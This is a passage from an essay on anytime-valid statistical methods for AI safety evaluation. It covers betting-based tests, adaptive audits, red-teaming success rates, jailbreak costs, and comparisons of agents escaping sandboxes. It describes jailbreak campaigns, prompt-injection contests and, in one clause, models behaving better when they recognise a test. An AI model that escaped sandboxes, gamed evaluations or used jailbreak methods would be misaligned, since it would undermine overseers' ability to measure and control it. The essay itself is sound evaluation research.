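| E-process betting on a gap of exactly 0.2 points | 162,000 | 97,000 |
| E-process with bets spread over many gaps | 200,000 | 120,000 |

The spread bet is the realistic choice because nobody knows the gap beforehand. It saves almost nothing on average and may need 78,000 extra scenarios per model. With only 1,800 scenarios per model, even the fixed-sample test has about a 6% chance of finding a difference, barely more than its false-alarm rate. The results therefore don't justify ranking either newer model above the other on this measure.

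Anthropic also could not easily produce enough scenarios. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a similar Anthropic test. The test's roughly 1,700 scenarios come from 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Adding 100,000 variations on those 26 sandboxes would not add 100,000 independent observations.

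The comparison with Mythos 5 is completely different. The same formula gives 17 scenarios per model, though an exact test would need a few more with such small numbers. An e-process can run the models in pairs, one fresh scenario for each. The evaluator bets half the starting dollar on rates of 39% and 3.1%, and keeps the other half for a bet in the opposite direction. The first bet multiplies its stake by

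- 2.27 if only Mythos 5 goes outside the sandbox
- 0.95 if neither does
- 0.27 if both do
- 0.11 if only Mythos 5.2 does.

Each of these factors is the probability of an outcome under the bet divided by its probability if both models had the average rate of 21%. The expected factor is at most 1 whatever rate the models share, so the bet is valid. Five pairs in a row in which only Mythos 5 goes outside would turn the half-dollar into about $30 and end the test. The test needs about 18 scenarios per model on average, and a maximum of 25 gives 80% power.

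Continuous looking saves nothing here either compared with a fixed sample of 17, but choosing that sample requires the evaluator to know in advance that the gap is enormous. A more cautious evaluator might plan to detect a doubling from 3.1% to 6.2%, which takes about 720 scenarios per model. If the older model's rate is actually 39%, an e-process that bets on a doubling still stops after about 37 scenarios per model, while a five-look O'Brien–Fleming design stops at its first look, after about 148. Savings are large when the difference is much bigger than the evaluator planned for. In tests where an agent might do real damage, stopping after 37 scenarios instead of 720 also reduces that risk.

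### Adaptive trials and betting lead to the same tests

Medical statisticians have long had their own method for changing a trial midway, called an adaptive design. Investigators can look at the first results and then choose a new sample size, even by a rule they never wrote down. Brannath and Fischer (2026) prove in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that these designs are formally equivalent to tests that multiply e-values from successive stages.

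The link is the conditional error, which is the false-alarm rate that the investigators may still use in the rest of the trial after the first stage. It can be higher or lower than α, but its average under the null hypothesis must be at most α, so dividing it by α gives an e-value. Conversely, α times the current wealth, capped at 1, gives a conditional error.

An evaluator can use this to switch from betting to an ordinary test. In the earlier campaign against "the harm rate is at most 1%", wealth was 4.4 after four prompts. The conditional error was 0.05 × 4.4 = 22%, so the evaluator could have run a final batch of 200 new prompts and tested it at the 22% level. Four harmful outputs would have been enough to reject, whereas a new test at 5% would have required six. If the true harm rate is 2%, the lower threshold raises the chance of rejecting from 21% to 57%.

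The two traditions still build different tests. An adaptive design is designed to use all of α, so its final wealth is either 0 or exactly 1/α. A typical e-process wastes some of α in two ways. It may jump far past 20, as in the campaign that ended at 62, or it may finish at a value such as 10, which is too low to reject at the 5% level. Koning and van Meer give an example of the second kind of waste, in which power rises from 79% to 84% if the evaluator rejects at random when the final wealth is below 20, with a probability proportional to that wealth (one half at 10). Few safety teams would want to justify a random decision, but the five-point gain shows how much evidence the original test left unused.

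Brannath and Fischer also show how to improve many e-value tests so that they use all of α, provided the worst-case behavior of the e-values under the null hypothesis is known. The improved test is somewhat less flexible than an ordinary one. A test designed to end at exactly 0 or 20 can't end with an e-value of 62, which would also justify rejection at the 2% level, or with one of 10, which another team could use as a starting stake.

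### How much early stopping is free

Koning and van Meer argue that anytime validity need not reduce power. They apply the construction that turned Pocock's design into a bet to any fixed-sample test, tracking the probability under the null hypothesis that the test will eventually reject. The resulting test is anytime-valid and agrees with the original at the end, so it keeps the full 91% power in their example.

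The paper's title overstates the benefit for an evaluator who needs a quick decision. The method lets the evaluator look at the results at any time and carry the remaining conditional error into a new test without penalty, but it doesn't guarantee an early rejection. In the paper's example, the probability of an eventual rejection stays above 99.9% after score 77, but the test can't formally reject before score 100 because one extreme final score could still reverse the result. If the evaluator rejects once this probability passes some value γ, the false-alarm rate can be as high as α/γ. With α = 5% and γ = 90%, for example, the limit is 5.6%.

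A fixed-sample test that counts harmful outputs can sometimes stop early. The earlier 1,000-prompt test rejects at 16 harmful outputs, and later prompts can't lower that count, so the evaluator can stop at the sixteenth without changing either error rate. At a harm rate of 5%, this happens after 320 prompts on average. An e-process that bets on a rate of 2% would stop after about 130, but a team that has already planned a fixed test can get the reduction from 1,000 to 320 without changing the test.

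### When to plan the looks

A planned design is better when the budget caps the sample size, results arrive in batches, and the difference that matters is small. A pre-release comparison on a fixed set of prompts usually meets all three conditions. Five O'Brien–Fleming looks barely reduce power in that setting, while an e-process could miss a modest regression. Planned looks also suit tests that several people must approve, because they can agree on the cut-offs beforehand.

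An open-ended red-teaming campaign meets none of these conditions. Nobody knows how many attempts the attackers will make, a success may come at any moment, and another team may continue the work later. Any planned maximum would be a guess, and exceeding it would raise the false-alarm rate. Spotify recommends always-valid tests when the sample size is hard to predict, or when data arrive continuously and the main aim is catching large regressions early.

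Teams can also use both kinds of test in one experiment. Spotify's *Lesson 2* advises analysing the main result only at the end, which gives the best chance of detecting a real effect, while separate tests continuously check whether the new version is making things worse. A safety team could do the same by running an e-process for serious harm alongside a fixed-sample comparison of overall harm rates. To limit the combined false-alarm rate to 5%, it can allot 1% to the e-process, which then stops when its wealth reaches 100, and 4% to the final comparison.

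## Red-teaming in which each attack depends on earlier results

Anytime-valid methods let evaluators stop whenever they like, but most red-teamers also choose each attack based on earlier results, dropping ideas that fail and developing ones that nearly work. This is a good way to find harmful output, but it changes what evaluators can conclude from the results.

### What an adaptive success rate measures

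*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that automates this process. One model writes a test prompt, the model under test answers, and a third model judges the answer. After an initial scan of 12 risk categories, the system focuses on those where it has found failures. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a plausible failure rate at random for each category, based on the results so far, and tests the category with the highest draw.

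Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in nine categories and 30% of the time in a tenth. If users' requests are spread evenly over the ten, it fails on 3.9% of them. A red team that learns to make 80% of its attempts in the tenth category will record an attack success rate of about 24%, rising towards 30% if it concentrates further. The recorded rate depends on how fast the team learns and how long it continues, and more data will not bring it closer to 3.9%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their failure rates do not estimate how often models fail in deployment.

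The rates for single categories can be biased in the other direction. Suppose the team makes one attempt in each category, makes nine more if that attempt succeeds, and otherwise moves on. In a category with a true success rate of 20%, the team reports 0% four times out of five and an average of 28% the rest of the time, so its reports average 5.6%. This is too low because the team never returns to a category after an unlucky first attempt. Shin and colleagues prove that favouring categories with good results biases each category's observed rate downwards, while stopping on a good result or reporting only the best category biases it upwards, so a campaign that does all three can be biased either way.

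CELEUS and the method of Hsu and Shekhar avoid these problems because the evaluator knows the probability of drawing each prompt and can weight the scores accordingly. A red-teamer's attacks can't be weighted this way because nobody knows the probability that the red-teamer will think of a particular attack.

The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven attacking models and seven judges. Its failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. The choice of attacker accounted for 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for 6%. When the same judges scored answers to a fixed set of prompts, the failure rate never exceeded 5.5%.

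The wording of the attacker's instructions can also affect how often attacks succeed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 attacks for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using the same attacking model and search method and changing only the instructions and the target. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. Naming the risk very broadly or very precisely worked better than using an intermediate level of detail.

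Human attackers differ at least as much. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get malicious instructions past several defences. The teams that eventually beat a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would also be about 89. A single success rate for that defence would therefore describe hardly any of the teams.

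### A claim that adaptive choice cannot break

An adaptive campaign can still test a claim about every category, such as "the harm rate is at most 1% in each". If the claim is true, the earlier bet on a harm rate of 5% is fair or unfavourable in every category, so the red team can pick any category next, provided it picks before seeing the output.

Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) prove this in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* for any rule that chooses the next category from past results. The rule affects only how quickly wealth grows when the claim is false. They also give a rule under which wealth eventually grows at the same rate as if the evaluator had known the most revealing category from the start. A rejection shows that at least one category exceeds 1%, but does not estimate the average.

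Showing that every category is safe takes far more data than showing that one is unsafe. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, calculate the minimum average number of observations needed for each conclusion. Suppose a model should give acceptable answers at least 85% of the time in each of 20 categories, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error. If one category has a true rate of 50%, showing that the model falls short takes at least 8 observations on average, and in principle they can all come from that category. If every category has a true rate of 95%, showing that all 20 meet the threshold takes an average of at least 52 observations in each, or more than 1,000 in total. An auditor who can run only 100 cases therefore needs to test a weaker claim.

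### The model's null and the auditor's null

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Siyu Zhou, Patrick Vossler and colleagues score each answer as 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A subgroup is any set of requests that makes up at least a stated share of all requests, 5% in their experiments. A failure mode is a subgroup whose average score is below a threshold q, for example 85%.

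The null hypothesis is that the model has no failure mode, meaning that every subgroup of at least the specified size averages q or better. An auditor who rejects it shows that the model has a failure mode.

This null is strict because a subgroup doesn't need a name or a common theme, so the null amounts to a claim about the hardest 5% of requests. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same request. If it fails on 1% of all requests, those failures make up a fifth of the hardest 5%, so the average score in that group is 80%. With a threshold of 85%, the model satisfies the null only if it fails on at most 0.75% of all requests.

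The auditor's null is the hypothesis that, within a budget of m cases, one particular auditor will reach a point after which every subgroup they pick is a failure mode. Rejecting it means that the model has passed that auditor's test.

At most one of the two nulls can be true, because an auditor can settle on failure modes only if the model has some. Zhou and colleagues can therefore test each null at the 5% level without splitting the 5% between the two tests. Both nulls are false when the model has a failure mode and the auditor does not settle on it.

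| | Auditor settles on failure modes | Auditor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model has a failure mode | Only "failure found" is correct | Both verdicts count as correct |
| Model has no failure mode | Impossible | Only "passed" is correct |

The top right cell is the dangerous one. A flawed model passes there, and the pass does not count towards the 5% error rate.

### Four ways to bet against the model

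The simplest of the four e-processes for the model's null is a likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative. With a threshold of 85% and an alternative of 50%, an acceptable answer multiplies wealth by 0.59 and a failure multiplies it by 3.33. An auditor who starts with a subgroup whose true rate of acceptable answers is 50% will typically reach a wealth of 20 after about nine cases.

Few auditors are that lucky. If an auditor first tests 40 cases from healthy subgroups and gets 36 acceptable answers, wealth falls below a millionth of a dollar. The auditor then typically needs another 51 cases from the failing subgroup to raise it to $20.

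The Shiryaev–Roberts method reduces this loss. Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed it in the 1960s to detect a change in a stream of data. The auditor divides the starting dollar among many possible starting points, say 250, and starts a separate bet at each one. The bet that starts at case 41 has lost no money on the healthy subgroups. It has to turn 0.4 cents into $20, which typically takes about 25 cases instead of 51. Like the earlier mixtures of bets, the total is an e-process.

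An auditor can also learn the alternative from earlier cases. Zhou and colleagues use a range of candidate rates below the threshold and give more weight to those that would have produced larger e-values so far. While the auditor is still testing healthy subgroups, the weight moves towards candidates just below 85%, which reduce the e-value only slightly. Once failures become common, it moves to lower rates. The paper calls this universal inference, though in practice it is the plug-in method with the null rate fixed at the threshold.

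The four e-processes combine these choices:

| E-process | Rate it bets on | Start of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Fixed in advance | First case |
| Learned alternative | Learned from earlier cases | First case |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, fixed alternative | Fixed in advance | Spread over many cases |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, learned alternative | Learned from earlier cases | Spread over many cases |

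### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

To test the auditor's null, the auditor bets on a rate above the threshold, so acceptable answers now increase the auditor's wealth. Betting before the budget is used up doesn't help. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test of this null can have more power than its false-alarm rate.

The proof compares two auditors with a budget of 40 who make identical choices for the first 39 cases. From case 40 onwards, the first auditor picks only failure modes and the second picks healthy subgroups. The auditor's null is true for the first auditor and false for the second, but their first 39 results have the same distribution. So if a test uses only those results and wrongly passes the model at most 5% of the time with the first auditor, it can pass the model at most 5% of the time with the second.

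In the dual test, the auditor updates the bet against the model after every case, starts the bet against the auditor's null when the budget runs out, and stops as soon as either bet's wealth reaches 20. With a threshold of 85% acceptable answers and a bet that the true rate is 95%, the fastest pass takes 27 acceptable answers in a row after the budget runs out. If the true rate is 95%, a pass typically takes about 59 cases beyond the budget. A failure verdict might come after ten cases, while a pass with a budget of 40 cases usually takes about 100 in total.

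A larger budget gives the auditor more time to search and makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues recommend larger budgets for high-risk uses and rare failure modes. To protect a typical user from a failure mode, they suggest a budget equal to the number of cases such a user might try. The auditor may keep adapting after the budget runs out.

### When a pass means that the model is robust

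Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, provided that the auditor is asymptotically consistent, meaning that if a failure mode exists, the subgroups it picks will eventually have average scores below the threshold. A pass from such an auditor, with a large enough budget, does imply that the model has no failure mode.

Many strategies satisfy this condition in theory. An auditor can even satisfy it by sampling requests at random, fitting a statistical model of which ones fail, and using the model to choose subgroups. But the condition only covers long-run behavior, so an auditor that satisfies it may still perform poorly after 40 cases.

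A weak auditor can pass a model that fails on a subgroup of requests. Suppose that 5% of requests form a subgroup in which only half the answers are acceptable, and that 95% of answers to other requests are acceptable. An auditor who always samples from all requests sees acceptable answers 92.75% of the time, which is well above 85%. With a well-chosen bet, the model typically passes after about 106 cases beyond the budget. The test correctly rejects this auditor's null, because the auditor never focuses on the failing subgroup. A developer who wanted a pass could deliberately choose such an auditor.

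Real attackers also differ widely in strength. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random and expert-guided combinations of known techniques for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones.

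A pass is therefore hard to interpret without evidence of how good the auditor is. One way to get this evidence is to plant known failures in copies of a model and count how often the auditor finds them. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work, but their first experiment works much like this.

### Altered science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated right and wrong answers instead of testing a real model, and gave each combination of subject and education level its own accuracy. Accuracy in chemistry was 92% to 96% in the healthy version, and 60% to 77%, 50% to 75%, or 25% to 40% in the flawed versions. The threshold was 85%, the budget was 40 cases, and each audit ended after at most 250.

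The adaptive auditor was a program that predicted the model's accuracy from the text of each question, retrained itself after every answer, and concentrated on questions with low predicted accuracy. It did not receive the subject or level of each question. The researchers ran each setting 100 times.

Among the e-processes used with this auditor, the Shiryaev–Roberts version with a learned alternative found failure modes most often. Learning the alternative generally helped. Spreading the starting points also helped with a learned alternative but made little difference with a fixed one. The adaptive auditor did much better than two auditors with fixed plans, one of which sampled evenly across the known subgroups. An auditor who knew where the failure was did better still and could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 observations.

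The two fixed-plan auditors often passed flawed models, as the theory predicts. Every method passed healthy models at a high rate, but the adaptive auditor needed considerably more cases to do so. It was better at finding questions on which the model did relatively poorly, so its results gave less evidence that the model was above the threshold.

Some audits reached the limit of 250 cases without either verdict. The paper shows the share of these inconclusive audits only as grey bars in its charts, without percentages. The methods ranked much the same with budgets of 10 and 70.

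The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but only 58% when identifying high-priority patients. Agreement was below the 83% threshold in 11 of the 28 categories.

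Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits per method, with a budget of 40 and a maximum of 400 comparisons. The Shiryaev–Roberts version with a learned alternative again had the highest power and needed the fewest comparisons, except for an auditor that knew in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor tested weak categories much more often than strong ones, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy in a category and how often it was tested. Zhou and colleagues again report inconclusive audits only in the charts.

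This is good evidence that an adaptive auditor can find real weaknesses quickly, but it is not evidence about false alarms, because the model's null hypothesis was false from the start. The system was wrong in 12% of the comparisons, and those comparisons alone form a subgroup larger than 5% with a score of zero. The paper tests false alarms only on simulated answers. All its auditors were programs, so how human red-teamers would perform is still unknown.

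### Hand-written jailbreaks

The guarantee for the model's null requires the auditor to draw each case at random from a subgroup that makes up at least 5% of requests, though the auditor may choose which subgroup. It does not cover a red-teamer who perfects a single prompt, because that prompt is not a random draw.

Suppose a model meets the 85% threshold in every large subgroup, but one strange prompt that no ordinary user would write always gets harmful output. Each time the red-teamer submits this prompt, the bet on 50% multiplies wealth by 3.33. After three submissions, wealth is 37 and the test rejects the model's null, even though the null is true. The red-teamer has found a real vulnerability, but a single prompt provides almost no evidence about 5% of requests.

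In the GPQA experiment, the auditor could choose individual questions without causing this problem because all simulated questions in the same subject and level had the same accuracy. According to the paper's appendix, the program usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. Real prompts on the same topic, however, can differ greatly.

The appendix also covers auditors who have no pool of requests and must write their own test cases. Ideally, such an auditor would know that the chosen subgroup is large enough and write cases that look like a random sample from it. Zhou and colleagues accept that the second requirement is especially hard to meet, whether a person or a model writes the cases. They recommend describing the audit in terms of the process that produced the cases. Any failure mode the auditor finds may be rarer among real requests than the 5% minimum. If the auditor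 finds none, that result applies only to the auditor's own biased selection of cases.

Even this weaker description can be hard to give for jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a campaign in which red-teamers tried to write one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight harmful requests. The requests were fixed and the attackers kept revising their strategies to fit them, so the attempts are not a random sample from any obvious population.

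One solution is to define the population as a pool of attacks. Timm and colleagues built theirs from 67 techniques, which yield more than 100 million combinations. Of 1,000 combinations chosen at random, 63 were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, so an ordinary 95% interval for the share of such jailbreaks in the pool is about 5% to 8%. The experts' 385 successes in 500 attempts don't support such an estimate, because the experts picked promising combinations. An adaptive auditor who suspects one role-play technique, for example, could still draw at random from all combinations that include it, as long as these make up at least 5% of the pool. The result would apply only to that pool, which excludes methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers.

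Another solution is to treat a whole attack campaign as one observation. The evaluator draws a harmful goal at random from a stated list, gives the attacker 50 attempts, and records only whether any attempt succeeded. The attacker can adapt freely during those attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate needs a precise definition of success, a distribution of goals, and stated conditions for the attacker, and this design meets that main requirement.

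Suppose the null hypothesis is that the attacker can achieve at most 10% of the goals. A bet on a 30% success rate multiplies wealth by 3 after each success and by 0.78 after each failure, so four successes in eight goals would bring it to about 30 and reject the null. If the attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next, the test remains valid, but the rejection may reflect skills acquired during the campaign. The rejection also applies only to this attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced its competition's results, so a different group might have produced quite different results.

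A claim about attack success has to state the number of attempts per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study with a different judge had recorded a 31% success rate from single answers to the same requests.

Using the auditor's null for jailbreaks requires care. With a threshold of 85%, a subgroup of attacks that succeeds one time in ten counts as healthy. A successful jailbreak among the first 40 attempts would not prevent the model from passing later. Raising the threshold to 99% makes the audit much stricter, but a pass then requires at least 299 harmless answers in a row after the budget is spent.

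For a single dangerous jailbreak, the population usually doesn't matter. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming is often an "existence proof" that shows a model can produce some harmful output, without estimating how often. If the red-teamer also wants to show that the prompt works reliably, they can stop editing it and test it on new outputs. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the prompt works at most half the time. A bet that it works 90% of the time then multiplies wealth by 1.8 after each success. Six successes in a row bring wealth from 1 to 34, enough to reject the null, however many other prompts the red-teamer tried first.

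## What a campaign that finds nothing can show

A campaign that finds no harmful outputs can't prove that a model never produces them, but it can rule out harm rates above some level. To show that a chatbot's harm rate is below 1%, for example, an evaluator can take "the harm rate is at least 1%" as the null hypothesis, draw prompts at random from a stated pool, and bet on harmless outputs. Rejecting this null supports a claim about the whole pool, unlike rejecting the auditor's null, which supports a claim about one auditor's search.

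### How boldly to bet

The most aggressive bet stakes all current wealth on the next output being harmless. Odds that are fair at a harm rate of exactly 1% multiply wealth by 1/0.99 after each clean prompt. At higher rates the bet loses money on average, so the same bet tests the whole null hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more. Wealth reaches 20 once 0.99^n falls to 0.05, which takes 299 clean prompts. A fixed-sample test that allows no harmful outputs needs the same number, so checking after every prompt does not require more prompts here.

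The drawback is that one harmful output permanently reduces the evaluator's betting wealth to zero. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has about a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 299 prompts and so failing the test.

A bet on a rate of 0.1% can continue after a harmful output, which multiplies wealth by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. A clean prompt multiplies wealth by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring wealth to 20.

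| Bet | No harmful outputs | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | 299 | impossible | impossible |
| Harm rate of 0.1% | 332 | 586 | 840 |
| Harm rate of 0.5% | 595 | 733 | 870 |
| Half on no harm, half on 0.1% | 313 | 663 | 917 |

With the bet on 0.1%, a harmful output adds about 254 clean prompts to the test instead of ending it. In exchange, the test requires 33 extra clean prompts when there are no harmful outputs. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model always passes eventually, after about 445 prompts on average.

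A fixed-sample test that allows one harmful output needs 473 prompts, compared with 587 for this bet. But the evaluator has to choose the fixed-sample test before starting, and can't switch to it after seeing a harmful output at prompt 200.

With the bet on 0.1%, the e-value grows in the long run only if the true rate is below about 0.39%. A model with a rate of 0.5% is well within the limit but has only about an even chance of ever passing. With a bet on 0.5%, the same model would always pass eventually, after about 1,940 prompts on average.

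An evaluator who restarts the count after each harmful output and waits for 299 harmless outputs in a row will eventually pass any model that sometimes gives harmless answers. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would need about 1,900 prompts on average to produce such a streak.

### The rule of three

The bet on no harm also gives an upper limit for the harm rate. After n prompts with no harmful output, it rules out every rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, and calculates a limit of 0.57% for 520 such prompts.

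An evaluator who has committed to this method can update the limit after every clean prompt. The method wrongly excludes the true rate only if the initial run of clean prompts is long enough to exclude it, which happens at most 5% of the time. After the first harmful output, the last limit remains valid but can't be lowered further. For example, if the first harmful output comes on prompt 521, the limit stays at 0.57%.

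Each tenfold reduction in the rate to rule out needs about ten times as many prompts.

| Rate to rule out | Clean prompts, betting on no harm | Clean prompts, betting on a tenth of that rate | The same bet after one harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 586 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,327 | 5,884 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 33,285 | 58,867 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 332,858 | 588,699 |

Real harm rates can lie near the bottom of this table. Ruling out GPT-5.4's rate of disallowed self-harm content, 3.7 per 100,000 responses, would take about 81,000 clean responses from a new model.

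### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur approaches the same problem through the odds that a model is unsafe. The evidential ceiling of an evaluation is the largest factor by which one result can change those odds within a fixed testing budget. Suppose an unsafe model has harm rate p_u and an acceptable one has the lower rate p_s. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

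Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%, which gives little reason to release it.

The inverse of this ratio is betting wealth, so a ratio of 0.05 corresponds to a wealth of 20. A one-dollar bet that the rate is 0.05%, against the null hypothesis that it is at least 0.1%, grows to $1.30 after 520 clean prompts. Kaur's ratio therefore remains valid under continuous monitoring if the evaluator states both rates in advance.

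Kaur sets the required ratio at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one, and O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the ratio must fall to 0.01. If an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

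For a budget of N prompts and a required ratio τ, the lowest unsafe rate that a clean result can address is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The exact boundary depends on the chosen comparison. If an acceptable model never produces the harm at all, it drops to about 0.7 in 100,000. A judge that also counts borderline answers raises the measured rate, which can move a category back above the boundary.

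### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

A skilled attacker can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The evidence from a failed attack depends on the ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if unsafe models had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If it breaks 90% of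 both, a failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

This is a good argument for measuring how well red-teamers distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, but the numbers are illustrative. To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose the campaign succeeds in nine out of ten runs against this control. A 95% interval for q₁ then extends down to about 55%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds, whereas it would divide them by nine if q₁ were 90%.

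Overestimating q₁ also breaks the anytime-valid guarantee. With assumed rates of 90% and 10%, two failed campaigns bring wealth to 81 and clear the model. An unsafe model should pass this way only 1% of the time, but if q₁ is really 55%, it passes 20% of the time.

The success rate against acceptable models, q₀, is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which understates the evidence. Both rates also change with the attack budget. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared multi-turn attacks under their usual settings and under a limit of three retries per turn, ten interactions and no restarts. Some methods depended much more than others on the larger budget, so an evaluator can't measure q₁ with one budget and apply it to another. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would also lower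 q₁.

Kaur's formulas assume roughly independent trials. When a red-teamer bases each of 100 attempts on the previous ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch with a new operator or random seed.

Benchmarks violate the independence assumption when their prompts share templates. As an extreme example, suppose 520 prompts come from 52 templates and all ten prompts from a template always get the same verdict. If 1% of possible templates produce harm, the benchmark has a 59% chance of showing no harm, compared with 0.5% for 520 independent prompts.

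Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur points out that Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, but had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what users experience.

### What it would cost to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of jailbreak techniques, and none was universal against two of their targets, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of combinations drawn in the same random way are universal. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, around 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

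The expert-guided attacks don't tighten this limit because they weren't drawn at random. Their failure may still be more informative than that of the random attacks, because they worked far more often against Grok 4.5. Grok is a rough positive control, though its safeguards may have quite different weaknesses.

Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. Their formula multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to check a combination and the number of combinations the attacker would try. The attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. For Grok 4.5, the estimates range from $102 to $206 in the four areas where the researchers found universal jailbreaks. Where they found none, they used the rule of three to replace the zero in the formula with 3, and reported "more than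 $14,200".

They interpret this figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. That overstates the result, because an upper limit on the share of working combinations gives a lower limit only on the *average* cost of a random search. A lucky attacker can pay much less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,420. An attacker with a better method than random search could succeed that early more often.

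The count of zero is also uncertain, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed. At that error rate, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would typically score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The formula also discounts near-duplicate successes, but a clean campaign has no successes to compare, so this correction can't show whether its failures mostly repeated a few ideas.

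### Time to the first success

An evaluator can measure how many attempts an attack takes to succeed, instead of whether it succeeds within a budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) discounts successes by the number of steps they needed, since one method may use 500 optimisation steps while another rewrites the request once. Discounting makes comparisons fairer but gives no guarantee about attacks that have not yet succeeded.

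Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live, can include unfinished attacks. An attack that ends without success is censored, meaning that its time to success is longer than the time spent by an unknown amount. Suppose attackers pursue 100 harmful goals and achieve 20 with their first strategy. Money then runs out for 40 of the other 80 goals, chosen at random, and a second strategy achieves 10 of the remaining 40. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the survival rates at each step, 80% and 75%, and estimates that 60% of goals would withstand both strategies. Treating the 40 abandoned goals as safe would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 50%.

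*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for an automated system that tries to get AI agents to carry out harmful tasks. The system tries up to ten strategies per task, each with up to ten turns. The paper summarises the results by adding up the share of tasks broken after one strategy, after two, and so on up to ten. If the system breaks half the tasks with its first strategy and no others later, the total is 5. If it breaks the same half only with its tenth strategy, the total is 0.5, although the final success rate is 50% in both cases.

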